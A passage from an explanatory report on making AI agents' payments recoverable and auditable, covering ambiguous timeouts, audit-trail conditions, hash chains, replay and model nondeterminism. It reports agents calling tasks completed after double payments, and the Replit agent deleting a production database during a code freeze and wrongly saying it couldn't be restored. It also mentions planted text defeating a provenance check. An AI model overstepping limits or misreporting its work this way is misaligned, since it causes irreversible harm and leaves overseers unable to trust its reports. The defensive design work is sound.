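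Software can also work out the next safe step and recommend it to the model. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, a planner tracks every situation that still fits the evidence, and a filter blocks any action that would be unsafe in at least one of them. If there is no safe way to finish, the design permits "unknown" as a final result or hands the task to a person. Two models reached verifiably safe completion in 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice, compared with 9 when they had only the evidence and the filter. However, the planner was given the possible delays and outcomes in advance, which a company usually wouldn't know.

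### Can a company trust the agent's report?

In the main tests of Li's study, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs. In 80% of them it also listed nothing as uncertain, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to look further.

These reports can be honest. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn and the request timed out. It found no post, tried again, checked the list of posts once more, sent the remaining email and reported completion. Its report seems to have been accurate until the post from the first attempt also went live soon afterwards.

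The 90% figure means that a "completed" report is very little help in detecting a duplicate, and the list of uncertain operations isn't much better. The figure is not the share of "completed" reports that are false. If faults are rare, most such reports will be correct.

For invoice 1187, the manager should rely on the bank's records, ideally checking them again after any delayed request has had time to go through. A check at 14:06 could miss a second payment at 14:20, but a check against the next morning's statement would find it. The executor's log, which the agent doesn't write, already marks the outcome as unknown, so staff can see which payments to check. When an agent reports that it is unsure, the company should treat the report as useful work, not as a failed task, because a target based only on completed tasks would reward agents for claiming success when they are unsure.

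### Simulated services and short tasks

Li's percentages apply only after a fault has occurred, and the study doesn't estimate how often faults occur at real services. If one payment in 10,000 were delayed the way Li simulated, a duplicate rate of 56% would mean about one double payment in 18,000, or one every three years for a company that pays 500 invoices a month. A company with an unreliable connection could have many more.

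The results are also quite uncertain statistically because they come from just twelve types of task. GPT-6 Astra's 25% on late requests, for example, has a 95% interval of 13% to 42%. The proofs don't depend on these samples, and the large differences between services with and without keys are much more certain than the ranking of individual models.

The longest tasks had about ten actions. Longer work gives an agent more chances to make a mistake or lose track of an unresolved request. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a single decision after a timeout, and in one set of 128 trials it left the matter unresolved every time. The same model caused duplicates in 65% of late-request runs in LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls. The prompts and tasks differed, but a cautious answer to one question is weak evidence of how a model will act over a whole task.

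Trofimov and Novikov studied errors that arose naturally in recorded runs. The agents wrote blocks of code containing several actions. When a block failed partway through, the agent rewrote the code and ran it again. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of these recoveries left harm behind (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). About two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and others deleted data or ordered the wrong product. Across the whole sample, 51 runs included a harmful action, and the harm remained at the end of 49 of them.

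These runs also took place in a simulated environment, mostly a shopping application, and only 9 of the 200 sampled cases used models from 2026. Current models may well do better. But these duplicates did not require a lost message, and the agent could have checked the application's records, which already included the completed actions, before running the code again.

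## What must an audit trail record, and what makes it trustworthy?

The auditor who reviews invoice 1187 the following spring can only be as sure of her conclusions as the company's records allow.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. The goal is accountability, which means that somebody can determine whether the system followed the company's policy and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. A company can audit extensively and still lack accountability if its log records only "payment successful".

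### Five conditions

In Nian and colleagues' scheme, an audit verdict covers an action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and how well protected the evidence is. Each of these requires its own condition:

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the log for invoice 1187 could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It mentions a payment but not the amount or the account number |
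| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits the faulty first proposal, or the timeout and the retry |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with policy? | It doesn't give the time of the approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the executor but not the clerk or the manager |
| Evidence integrity | Can she trust the evidence? | Anyone with access to the database can edit it unnoticed |

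Two numbers measure the first condition. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. A company that only counts log entries would measure coverage but not fidelity. If all 100 of a month's payments appear in the log, but each entry has only one of the five fields needed to reconstruct the payment, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 20%.

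Nian and colleagues illustrate lifecycle coverage with an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. A policy check blocked the first version of the email, and a person approved a modified one. If the log records only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or a second attempt to get around the policy.

Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. They don't prove that the list is complete or give guidance on how high a company should set its thresholds.

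### One missing field

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any payment above 1,000 euros before the executor sends it. The payment system's log records that the executor sent 4,800 euros for invoice 1187 at 14:03. A separate approvals table shows that the finance manager approved the payment, but the table has no column for the time.

If an audit trail omits approval times, an auditor can't decide whether a payment complied, however many entries the trail contains. A reviewer may have approved the payment at 14:02, or at 16:30 after somebody noticed that the paperwork was missing, but the records would be identical.

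Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. If any field that a policy needs is missing from every relevant entry, the policy's result is ⊥ ("undecidable"), whatever else the log contains. They say the result isn't deep, but it gives builders a practical test. Before the agent goes live, builders can write down each rule and check that the log has every field the rule needs.

Existing logs often fail this test. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that ran an automatic monitor over recorded agent runs. The records rarely included approvals and never included times. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because it couldn't detect whether someone had approved a risky action first.

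A missing approval shows a violation only if the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. For one email, the approval server's log is complete and contains no approval, so the firm's claim is false. For another, the firm lost the relevant hour of the log while moving its storage. The correct verdict for that email is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate finding about poor record-keeping.

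One unapproved payment disproves the claim that a manager approves every payment, but supporting the claim requires matching every payment to an approval. Zhao therefore wants companies to set a claim's terms before anyone checks the records. "A person approves every payment" would become "every payment above 1,000 euros that the executor sent in March complied with version 12 of the payment rules". The company would also specify which records would settle the claim, who writes them and how the auditor will decide.

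### A record for invoice 1187

The table shows what the entries for invoice 1187 should contain between them, assuming that the bank accepts idempotency keys and had already paid when the first request timed out:

| Field | Content | What it lets the auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and its hash | Version 2: pay 4,800 euros to the supplier's full account number; hash 7c1e… | That the company paid what the manager approved |
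| Identities | The clerk who asked, the agent and its version, the manager, the executor | Who did what |
| Policy version and result | Version 12; above the agent's 1,000-euro limit, so a person must decide | Which rules applied that day |
| What the approver was shown | A copy of the screen, with the amount, account number and invoice | What the manager could have noticed |
| Decision | Approved at 14:02 under a verified login, valid until 17:00 | That approval came first, from someone with authority |
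| Idempotency key | The key stored with version 2 | That both attempts belong to one payment |
| Attempts | Sent at 14:03:00, no reply by 14:04:40; sent again at 14:05:00 | Why two requests exist |
| Service's reply | The bank's confirmation and payment reference, exactly as received | That the payment appears on the bank statement |
| Final state | Succeeded at 14:05 | That nobody still needs to act |

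The superseded first proposal keeps its own entries. The copy of the screen is easy to leave out and can't show what the manager understood, but without it an auditor can't tell whether she saw the account number or only the agent's summary.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record, with added hashes of the documents the agent read and the software it was running. If a line hidden in a PDF caused a bad payment, investigators could then trace the payment back to that file. The record leaves out the model's written reasoning, because it varies between models, it may be confidential, and the model's provider sometimes forbids customers to log it. Replaying a run requires additional data, including the model's recorded replies.

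Links between pieces of information and their source documents seem worth recording. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 test runs, and with their full record they could identify the step where the fault began in 98% of them. Without these links, the figure fell to 48%. They chose faults that their record was designed to catch, so real incidents would probably be harder to trace.

Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. In one of the Flight Recorder tests, a text search of an ordinary log for the result of a safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the corresponding field returned only the relevant one.

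### Intention first, outcome afterwards

The executor saves "dispatched" before it calls the bank, so that it won't send the payment again after a crash. Writing the intention first and the outcome afterwards also helps the auditor:

| When the executor crashes | Log with both entries | Log with only an entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Just before it sends the request | Intention, no outcome | Nothing |
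| After the bank has paid, before the outcome is in the log | Intention, no outcome | Nothing |
| After it has written the outcome | Intention and outcome | Outcome |

If an executor writes to the company's log only after making a payment, a crash between the two steps can leave the payment unrecorded. If it also writes an entry beforehand, the log will show that entry without a matching one for the result.

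Nian and colleagues raise a related problem with longer stages of a run. If a log contains nothing about a policy check, the auditor can't tell whether the check never happened or just wasn't recorded. They suggest explicitly logging the start and end of each stage, but consider the measurement problem unsolved.

The order works only if the first entry is on permanent storage before the request goes out, because a crash would erase an entry held only in memory. If the log is full or unreachable, the executor should refuse to pay. A logging fault can therefore stop the company's payments, but for a 4,800-euro invoice this is usually better than a payment with no record.

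### Why the agent shouldn't write it

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the production database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. This happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

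Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner use the deletion as one of their scenarios. Investigators need to know which command ran, which safety rule evaluated it and whether a person approved it. The agent's account is weak evidence on all three points, because a model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text. The account can be wrong even if the agent isn't being deceptive, as when agents in Li's tests reported success after a double payment.

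Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the code around the model to write each record, in a store that the agent can't change. For invoice 1187, the approval service records the manager's decision and the executor records the payment. The executor should copy the bank's reply directly from its connection to the bank, since text that passes through the agent may contain something an attacker planted. In the study of recorded runs, one planted line about where information had come from defeated a simple check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The company can also keep the agent's explanation if the log labels it as the agent's statement.

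### A chain of three entries

Keeping the agent away from the log doesn't stop an administrator from editing it later. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that controls agents' actions from a separate machine, each entry's hash covers the previous entry's hash, a sequence number and the new entry's contents:

hash of entry i = SHA-256(hash of entry i − 1, i, contents of entry i)

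SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces results too long to calculate by hand, but a toy rule shows the principle. Each new hash is the remainder when 7 times the previous hash, plus the amount in the new entry, is divided by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

Suppose a faulty executor pays 5,200 euros although the manager approved only 4,800. Somebody later changes the approval to 5,200 to hide the mistake:

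| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Amount after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager approves | 4,800 | 812 | 5,200 | 215 |
| 2. Executor sends | 5,200 | 914 | 5,200 | 723 |
| 3. Bank confirms | 5,200 | 631 | 5,200 | 291 |

If the forger changes only the amount, the first entry no longer matches its stored hash of 812. If he also replaces 812 with 215, the second entry stops matching, because its hash of 914 depended on 812. To hide the change, he has to recalculate every hash to the end of the log. The toy rule is weak because an approval for 5,797 euros also gives 812. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

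### What a chain misses

A forger who holds the only copy can recalculate the whole chain. The new version ends in 291 and is internally consistent, so the auditor cannot know that the log once ended in 631.

The most recent entry is also vulnerable, because no later entry depends on it. The Flight Recorder tests tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain chain caught edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry. Adding one hash over each group of 100 entries closed this gap. The chain also failed to detect any of ten "forks", in which somebody keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people.

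A hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it. If a builder has copied sample code that records every approver as "admin", the chain will preserve that name no matter who approved the action.

Omissions are harder to deal with than edits, and Zhao proves that no test of the company's own log can rule them out. Suppose the log shows two payments, both properly approved. These may have been the only payments, or the executor may have made a third without approval and never logged it. The log is the same in both cases, so any test that reads only the log must give the same result, even though "every payment had approval" is true only in the first case. Hashes and signatures don't help, because they cover only entries that exist.

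An auditor can find omissions only by comparing the log with a record that somebody else writes. Most agent systems don't provide one. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents, and in all of them only the harness (the software around the model) wrote the records. Readers of these records could identify the fault in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications planted in that study, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

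For payments, the bank statement is a second record, which the auditor should compare with the log in both directions. Checking each payment on the statement against the log finds payments that the executor never recorded, and checking each log entry against the statement finds entries for payments that never happened. This works only if every payment has to pass through the account the statement covers, because a payment from a second account at another bank wouldn't appear on it.

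Many other actions have no equivalent of a bank statement. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The owner could then use the receipts to find actions missing from the agent's own log, but only for services that had adopted the scheme.

### Signatures and outside witnesses

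Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the executor signs its entries, an administrator without the key can't rewrite them. But someone who controls the executor can sign a false history. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of a four-level integrity scale, above hash-chained records, append-only records and records with no protection. They note that signing an old log protects it only from then on, because someone could have changed it earlier.

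To expose a full rewrite, the company has to give the latest hash to somebody outside its control. If its auditor received 631 on the day of the payment, a chain that now ends that day in 291 is not the original. The auditor can hold this number without seeing any invoices. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log which can't be edited unnoticed still requires trust in its operator if the operator runs everything around it.

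The interval between deposits determines how much of the trail an intruder can rewrite. If deposits are made every hour on the hour, someone who takes over the system at 14:50 can rewrite everything since 14:00, including the record of the payment of invoice 1187.

Large logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the "root", remains. For a batch of 1,024 entries, the company can prove that one entry belongs to the batch by supplying ten other hashes. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) describes how trees let outsiders check efficiently that a log contains an entry and that a newer version still includes everything in an older one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, applies the same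 idea. Anyone can inspect these logs, and outsiders can compare the roots they have received to discover whether an operator has shown them different versions.

Bindschaedler and colleagues put the root of each batch on a public blockchain. They argue that, of the options they considered, only this one doesn't require two organisations in a dispute to have agreed on a witness beforehand. They estimate the cost per 100,000 entries at $2.30 on a network linked to Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. But they consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say that a timestamping service or a transparency log may be simpler for partners who already share an auditor. The accounts department probably needs nothing more elaborate than a regular deposit with its auditor.

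### A theorem about log integrity

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves that one design of agent system always keeps a proper log. Agents in this design can only propose changes. A program called the meta-agent checks each proposal against a list of rules and approves it, rejects it or escalates it to a person.

Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each proposal fits the budget alone, but together they total $105,000. The meta-agent handles them one at a time, so it approves the first and rejects the second. The log then has one entry for the approval and one for the rejection, and the second entry includes the name of the rule that the rejected proposal would have broken.

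The theorem guarantees that each decision adds exactly one log entry with the action, the time and the result, and that the entry for a refusal or escalation also includes the failed rule and the reason. It also guarantees that no step changes an earlier entry. This holds whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker controls them. The proof covers every kind of step the program can take. The three kinds that decide a proposal each add one entry and the others leave the log unchanged, so the property holds for a run of any length. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proof, but this argument is short enough to check by hand.

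The guarantee covers a mathematical description of the program. Sterling acknowledges that real software has bugs and recommends another protective layer around each agent. The description has no step in which an administrator edits the log file, so the theorem doesn't replace hash chains or outside witnesses. The theorem also relies on other software to record outside events accurately. An "approved" entry means the program changed its own records, but the bank may not have paid.

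Sterling extends the result to decisions by people, but the extended proof assumes that all activity stops until the person decides. An accounts department that waits hours for approvals could work like this only if it treated each invoice as a separate system.

### How large is the gap, and what does closing it cost?

Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. About 64% involve functions that accept unchecked input from the model. This is only indirect evidence about audit trails, because the scan looked for security faults, not missing log fields. The argument is that a system that accepts any input is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The count may also be too high. When a later version of the scanner was run on the assistant OpenClaw, its automatic triage classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms,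 mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, and found that few reported protecting records against tampering.

Keeping an audit trail need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues describe a program called Aegis that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, excluding any time spent waiting for a person. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

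An audit trail also needs little storage. The Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per entry, so a company that pays 500 invoices a month, with ten entries each, would add about 2.6 megabytes a month, not counting copies of the invoices.

When logs are missing, investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of what happened. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the words each agent writes. In texts written by four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the words to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identities, its accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. A company has to install the method beforehand, and it can't show whether a manager approved anything. For invoice 1187, the bank statement and the manager's emails would probably be more useful.

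All three results come from tools that members of the same group built. The results show that the separate parts are feasible, but nobody in the study carried out a complete audit of a working system.

### Privacy, secrets and deletion

A complete record of an agent's work can contain suppliers' bank details, employees' names, private emails and passwords. Nian and colleagues accept that such records can conflict with data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. People may also be entitled to have their data deleted, but a hash chain is designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Accounting rules may require the company to keep the payment record for years.

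Secrets such as passwords should never enter the log. The executor can record which credential it used without recording the credential itself. It has to remove secrets before calculating the hash, because removing them afterwards breaks the chain.

For personal data, the usual remedy is to keep the contents encrypted in a separate store and put only their hash in the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the program erases the encrypted contents when their retention period ends, keeps the original entry, and adds a new entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies because its hashes never covered the encrypted copy. The auditor can still see what the decision was, but nobody can read the deleted details.

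A plain hash can still give information away. If an entry contains the hash of a whole-euro amount below 10,000, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers, which nobody can test this way without the secret key. The same caution applies to anything deposited with outsiders, particularly on a public blockchain, where nobody can delete it later.

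Encryption also lets a company show an auditor only the entries she needs. The Flight Recorder derives a separate key for each entry, so the company can reveal three entries out of a thousand. But it derives these keys from a shared key for the whole batch, so the company can recreate an entry's key after deleting it, and destroying the batch key makes every entry in the batch unreadable. If individual suppliers or employees may ask for deletion, an independent random key for each record seems safer.

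According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether destroying a key counts as deletion under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person. An entry that gives the supplier's name and the time of payment may still identify a sole trader after the invoice is gone.

Erasing data can also mean that an auditor can no longer tell whether a past action followed policy. If the company erases the approval time along with the invoice, for example, an auditor can't establish that the manager approved the payment before it was made. The company should therefore set a retention period for each field. It might erase the copy of the manager's screen and the emails early, and keep the amount, the approver, the times and the bank's reference for as long as anyone may need to check the payment.

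## What can replaying an agent's run show?

Builders use "replay" for three things an auditor can do with a complete record of the invoice 1187 run. She can read the recorded timeline. She can re-run the company's program while other software supplies the recorded model replies and tool results. Or she can go back to a chosen point and call the model again.

| Method | What runs again | What it can establish about invoice 1187 | What it leaves open |
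|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Nothing | The manager approved 4,800 euros at 14:02, before the executor sent it | Whether the program would handle the same inputs the same way |
| Re-running on recorded results | The company's program, but not the model, the bank or other tools | Given these replies from the model, the program asks for approval and sends the approved payment | Whether the model would give those replies again |
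| Asking the model afresh | The program and the model | How often today's model proposes the right payment | What led the model to its proposal that day |

Feature names can be misleading. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs whose "exact" mode only checks whether the recording fixed the software environment and gave every model call a seed, a number that controls random choices. The mode does not re-run anything. The design treats running a prompt again a month later as a new experiment, because hosted models change.

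### Re-running on recorded results

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a replay system called SymTrace. During the original run, it copies every request to the model or a tool, along with the reply and its position in the run. It also saves the task, the starting state and the configuration. For invoice 1187, a replay of this kind would go as follows:

1. The company starts the same version of the program from the same starting state, on a machine without the bank's credentials.
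2. The program asks the model what to do with the invoice. The replay software intercepts the request and compares its contents and position with the record.
3. They match, so the software returns the recorded reply, and no request reaches the model.
4. The program looks up the order and later sends the payment. The software answers both calls from the record, so no money moves.
5. If any request differs from the record, the replay stops and reports the first difference.

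Stopping is the safe response to a mismatch, because searching ahead for a similar request could hide the point where the two runs diverged. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the record. For payments, that rule should never let an unmatched call through.

The replay works only if the record contains everything that could have changed the program's course:

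| What to capture | Why it matters for invoice 1187 |
|---|---|
| Full prompts, tool descriptions and the required reply format | The software needs them to match each request |
| Model version and the settings actually sent | These can differ from the settings that the program requested |
| The model's replies and all tool results, including errors | The timeout at 14:04:40 led to the retry |
| People's decisions | The manager's approval released the payment |
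| Clock readings and random values | The program compares the time with the 17:00 deadline |
| The order of parallel events | The manager and her deputy both clicked "approve" within seconds |
| Code version and starting state | A newer program might apply a different limit |

Systems differ in how they find the recorded reply to a call. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up a model's reply by a hash of the entire request, and a tool's reply by the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. By itself, such a hash can't distinguish two identical balance enquiries that returned 12,000 and then 9,000 euros. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, number the calls instead, so the second enquiry gets the second recorded answer. Their software stops if the program makes more or fewer calls of one type than in the recorded run, but it doesn't detect a change of order that leaves the counts the same.

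A replay may take a different path if a tool reads the clock or a database and the recorder doesn't capture the value. In Chawla and Koul's system, a call that the developer forgot to mark runs live during a replay. An unmarked payment call could therefore pay the supplier again, so the replay machine shouldn't hold bank credentials.

When it works, this kind of replay tests the ordinary software around the model. Suppose the model's recorded reply contains 4,800 euros but the stored proposal contains 5,200. If the replay produces 5,200 again, the program changed the amount. The replay can't confirm that the bank paid, because it reads a saved message instead of contacting the bank. It is also only as reliable as the log it uses.

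### Using a recorded failure to test a fix

A company can also re-run part of a recorded failure with new code. In one of Chawla and Koul's six test incidents, an agent sends an invoice in the wrong currency. Their test takes the model's first reply from the record but runs the invoicing tool live, so the tool receives the same faulty request. The old tool sends the invoice and fails the test, while a new version with a currency check blocks the invoice and passes.

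Replaying every reply from the record can't show whether a fix works, because the invoicing tool would never run and the test would return the recorded mistake even if someone had fixed the code. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which ones tests would catch. Tests with the tool running live caught 51, and tests that replayed everything caught none. The live-tool tests caught every change that let the original unsafe action through. But the incidents were short, and the researchers wrote them together with the tests and used simple programs in place of the models. Each recording also covers only one input, so a currency check that works for this invoice might still fail on another. A live tool that can move money or delete files should run in a test environment.

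### Repairing a failure or getting a different run

Luan and colleagues used replay to test whether methods meant to repair agents' failures fix the original mistake or whether the new run just succeeds by chance. Teams of agents built on three frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) each attempted 200 web tasks. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and people marked the earliest step in each failed run where an error could have been corrected.

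The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times. Rerunning the task from the start reproduced the failure in 67.97% of attempts. Replaying the record up to the marked step and then letting the model continue raised this to 80.78%. The share of failures that recurred in all three attempts rose from 41.42% to 52.43%.

The replayed part matched the original every time, but everything after it ran live. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but refused the later one because of a rate limit. Most replays also reused little of the original run, because in 71% of cases the error came after only two or three recorded steps. Replay's advantage over a fresh start was 9.8 percentage points in that group, compared with 25.7 points when at least nine steps could be reused. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgements found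 five clear errors.

The repair results were much less favourable to simply trying again:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after the agents reflect on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with advice from a separate critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random step, then continue | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step, then continue | 1 | 1.31% |
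| Replay to a suspicious step, then continue with a specific instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

The best method intervened at a better point in the run and also gave the model better guidance, but the experiment doesn't show how much each change helped. Even this method repaired only about one failure in five. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on web tasks, so the percentages may not apply to an accounts department.

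Successful runs were unstable too. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 of them three times each with the same configuration, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. So if an accounts agent mishandles an invoice on Monday and handles it correctly on Tuesday, the company has little evidence that anybody has fixed the problem.

### Recovery after a crash

Some software uses replay to resume interrupted work, an approach called durable execution. Temporal, a widely used system of this kind, divides a program into a workflow that decides what to do next and activities, such as model calls and payments, that interact with the outside world. It saves the result of each completed activity in an event history.

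If the machine running the workflow crashes, another machine typically starts the workflow code from the beginning. When the code reaches an activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the saved result instead of running the activity again. The code must take the same steps given the same history, so it has to read the time and any random values from the record. The model's reply must be saved for the same reason. If the program called the model again after a crash, it might get a different amount and continue with a payment that nobody had approved.

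A crash can still happen after the bank has paid but before Temporal has saved the result. Temporal's *Activity Definition* says that the system will then retry the activity, which could result in duplicate charges. Temporal guarantees that the activity appears to the workflow as "completed exactly once", although it may run several times.

Temporal recommends making the idempotency key from the workflow run and activity identifiers. This key stays the same across retries but changes if somebody starts a new workflow for the same invoice. A key stored with the proposal stays the same in both cases. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, which covers a similar system, warns developers to generate the key inside a recorded step, because a key generated elsewhere changes on replay.

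With LangChain's LangGraph, which restarts a paused step from its beginning, a payment placed before the pause can go out several times. Suppose a step pays a customs charge of 200 euros, which needs no approval, and then asks the manager about invoice 1187. She gives an incomplete answer, so the step asks again:

| Event | What the step does | Customs paid without a key | Customs paid with one stored key |
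|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Pays customs and pauses | 200 euros | 200 euros |
| First answer arrives | Starts over, pays customs, reads the answer and pauses again | 400 euros | 200 euros |
| Second answer arrives | Starts over, pays customs, reads both answers and continues | 600 euros | 200 euros |

The last column assumes that the payment service honours the key. Putting the customs payment in a separate step that finishes before the pause also prevents routine repeat payments, but a crash at the wrong moment can still cause one.

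Restarting can also attach an answer to the wrong question. LangGraph matches saved answers to pauses within a step by their order. If the code asks about invoices 1187 and 1188 and the order changes when the step restarts, the manager's "yes" to 1187 could approve 1188. The executor's hash check prevents this if each answer includes the hash of its proposal. LangGraph pauses by raising a special error, so code that catches all errors can also prevent the pause.

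### Effects that a replay can't take back

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem, called the output-commit problem, long before language models. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, point out that a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before a program sends such an output, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends the output, even if something fails later.

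For example, a program might pay 4,800 euros before saving the model's reply that contained the amount. After a crash, it queries the model again and gets 4,750. The company's records now show a payment of 4,750 euros, but the bank has sent 4,800. The executor prevents this by saving everything before it contacts the bank. Elnozahy and colleagues call the general method pessimistic logging. Waiting for each save slows the program down, but the delay hardly matters for an invoice that has already waited hours for a manager's approval.

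*Cordon* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. It lets an agent change local files provisionally and holds back outside effects until software has checked the whole piece of work. If the check fails, the software discards the local changes and never releases the effects. Once the effects are released, it can only audit them or compensate for them.

Other systems let an agent return to an earlier point during a task. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation together with the files in its workspace. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint, restore both, and continue with a short note about what it learned from the failed attempt. With both models used in the comparison, this produced more successes on 82 engineering tasks than continuing, restarting with notes or adding a safety reviewer.

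AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It restores the steps before the checkpoint from the log, so it doesn't repeat their effects. But if the agent paid invoice 1187 after the checkpoint, the restored conversation has no record of the payment, and the agent may try to pay it again. Its note may mention the payment, but an accounts department shouldn't depend on that.

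The same danger applies to approvals. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, lists as a known failure that an agent can regain authority it has already used. If the company restores a whole database to its 14:02 state, the manager's approval looks unused. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia want active approvals and the audit log kept in a separate store that a rollback doesn't touch. They also cite tests in which the model's server kept working data from an abandoned attempt. This data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

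### Why the same question can get another answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should in principle give the same answer.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

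Part of the cause is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. The lab gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding because the number it is added to is so large. The software that runs a model adds many numbers for each token, and the order may change with how many requests it processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. Other customers' traffic can therefore change which of two closely scored tokens is chosen, and everything after that token may differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change answers, and that small early differences can grow in models that write out long reasoning.

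Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this fix in SGLang, a program for running models. A company that runs its own model can use such software, but it also has to keep the same hardware and software versions.

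Customers of a hosted model have less control. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting. A provider may also update a model without changing its name. Luan and colleagues recorded the name "deepseek-v4-flash" and a temperature of zero, but warn that neither identifies a fixed version of the model.

A company doesn't usually need identical text. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes deciding in advance which properties of a result matter and checking them before the result takes effect. Two proposals for invoice 1187 with differently worded comments can be equivalent if the account number, amount, currency and invoice number agree. This check would still be necessary if the software were perfectly repeatable, because a model can give the same wrong account number every time.

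### What the record can't explain

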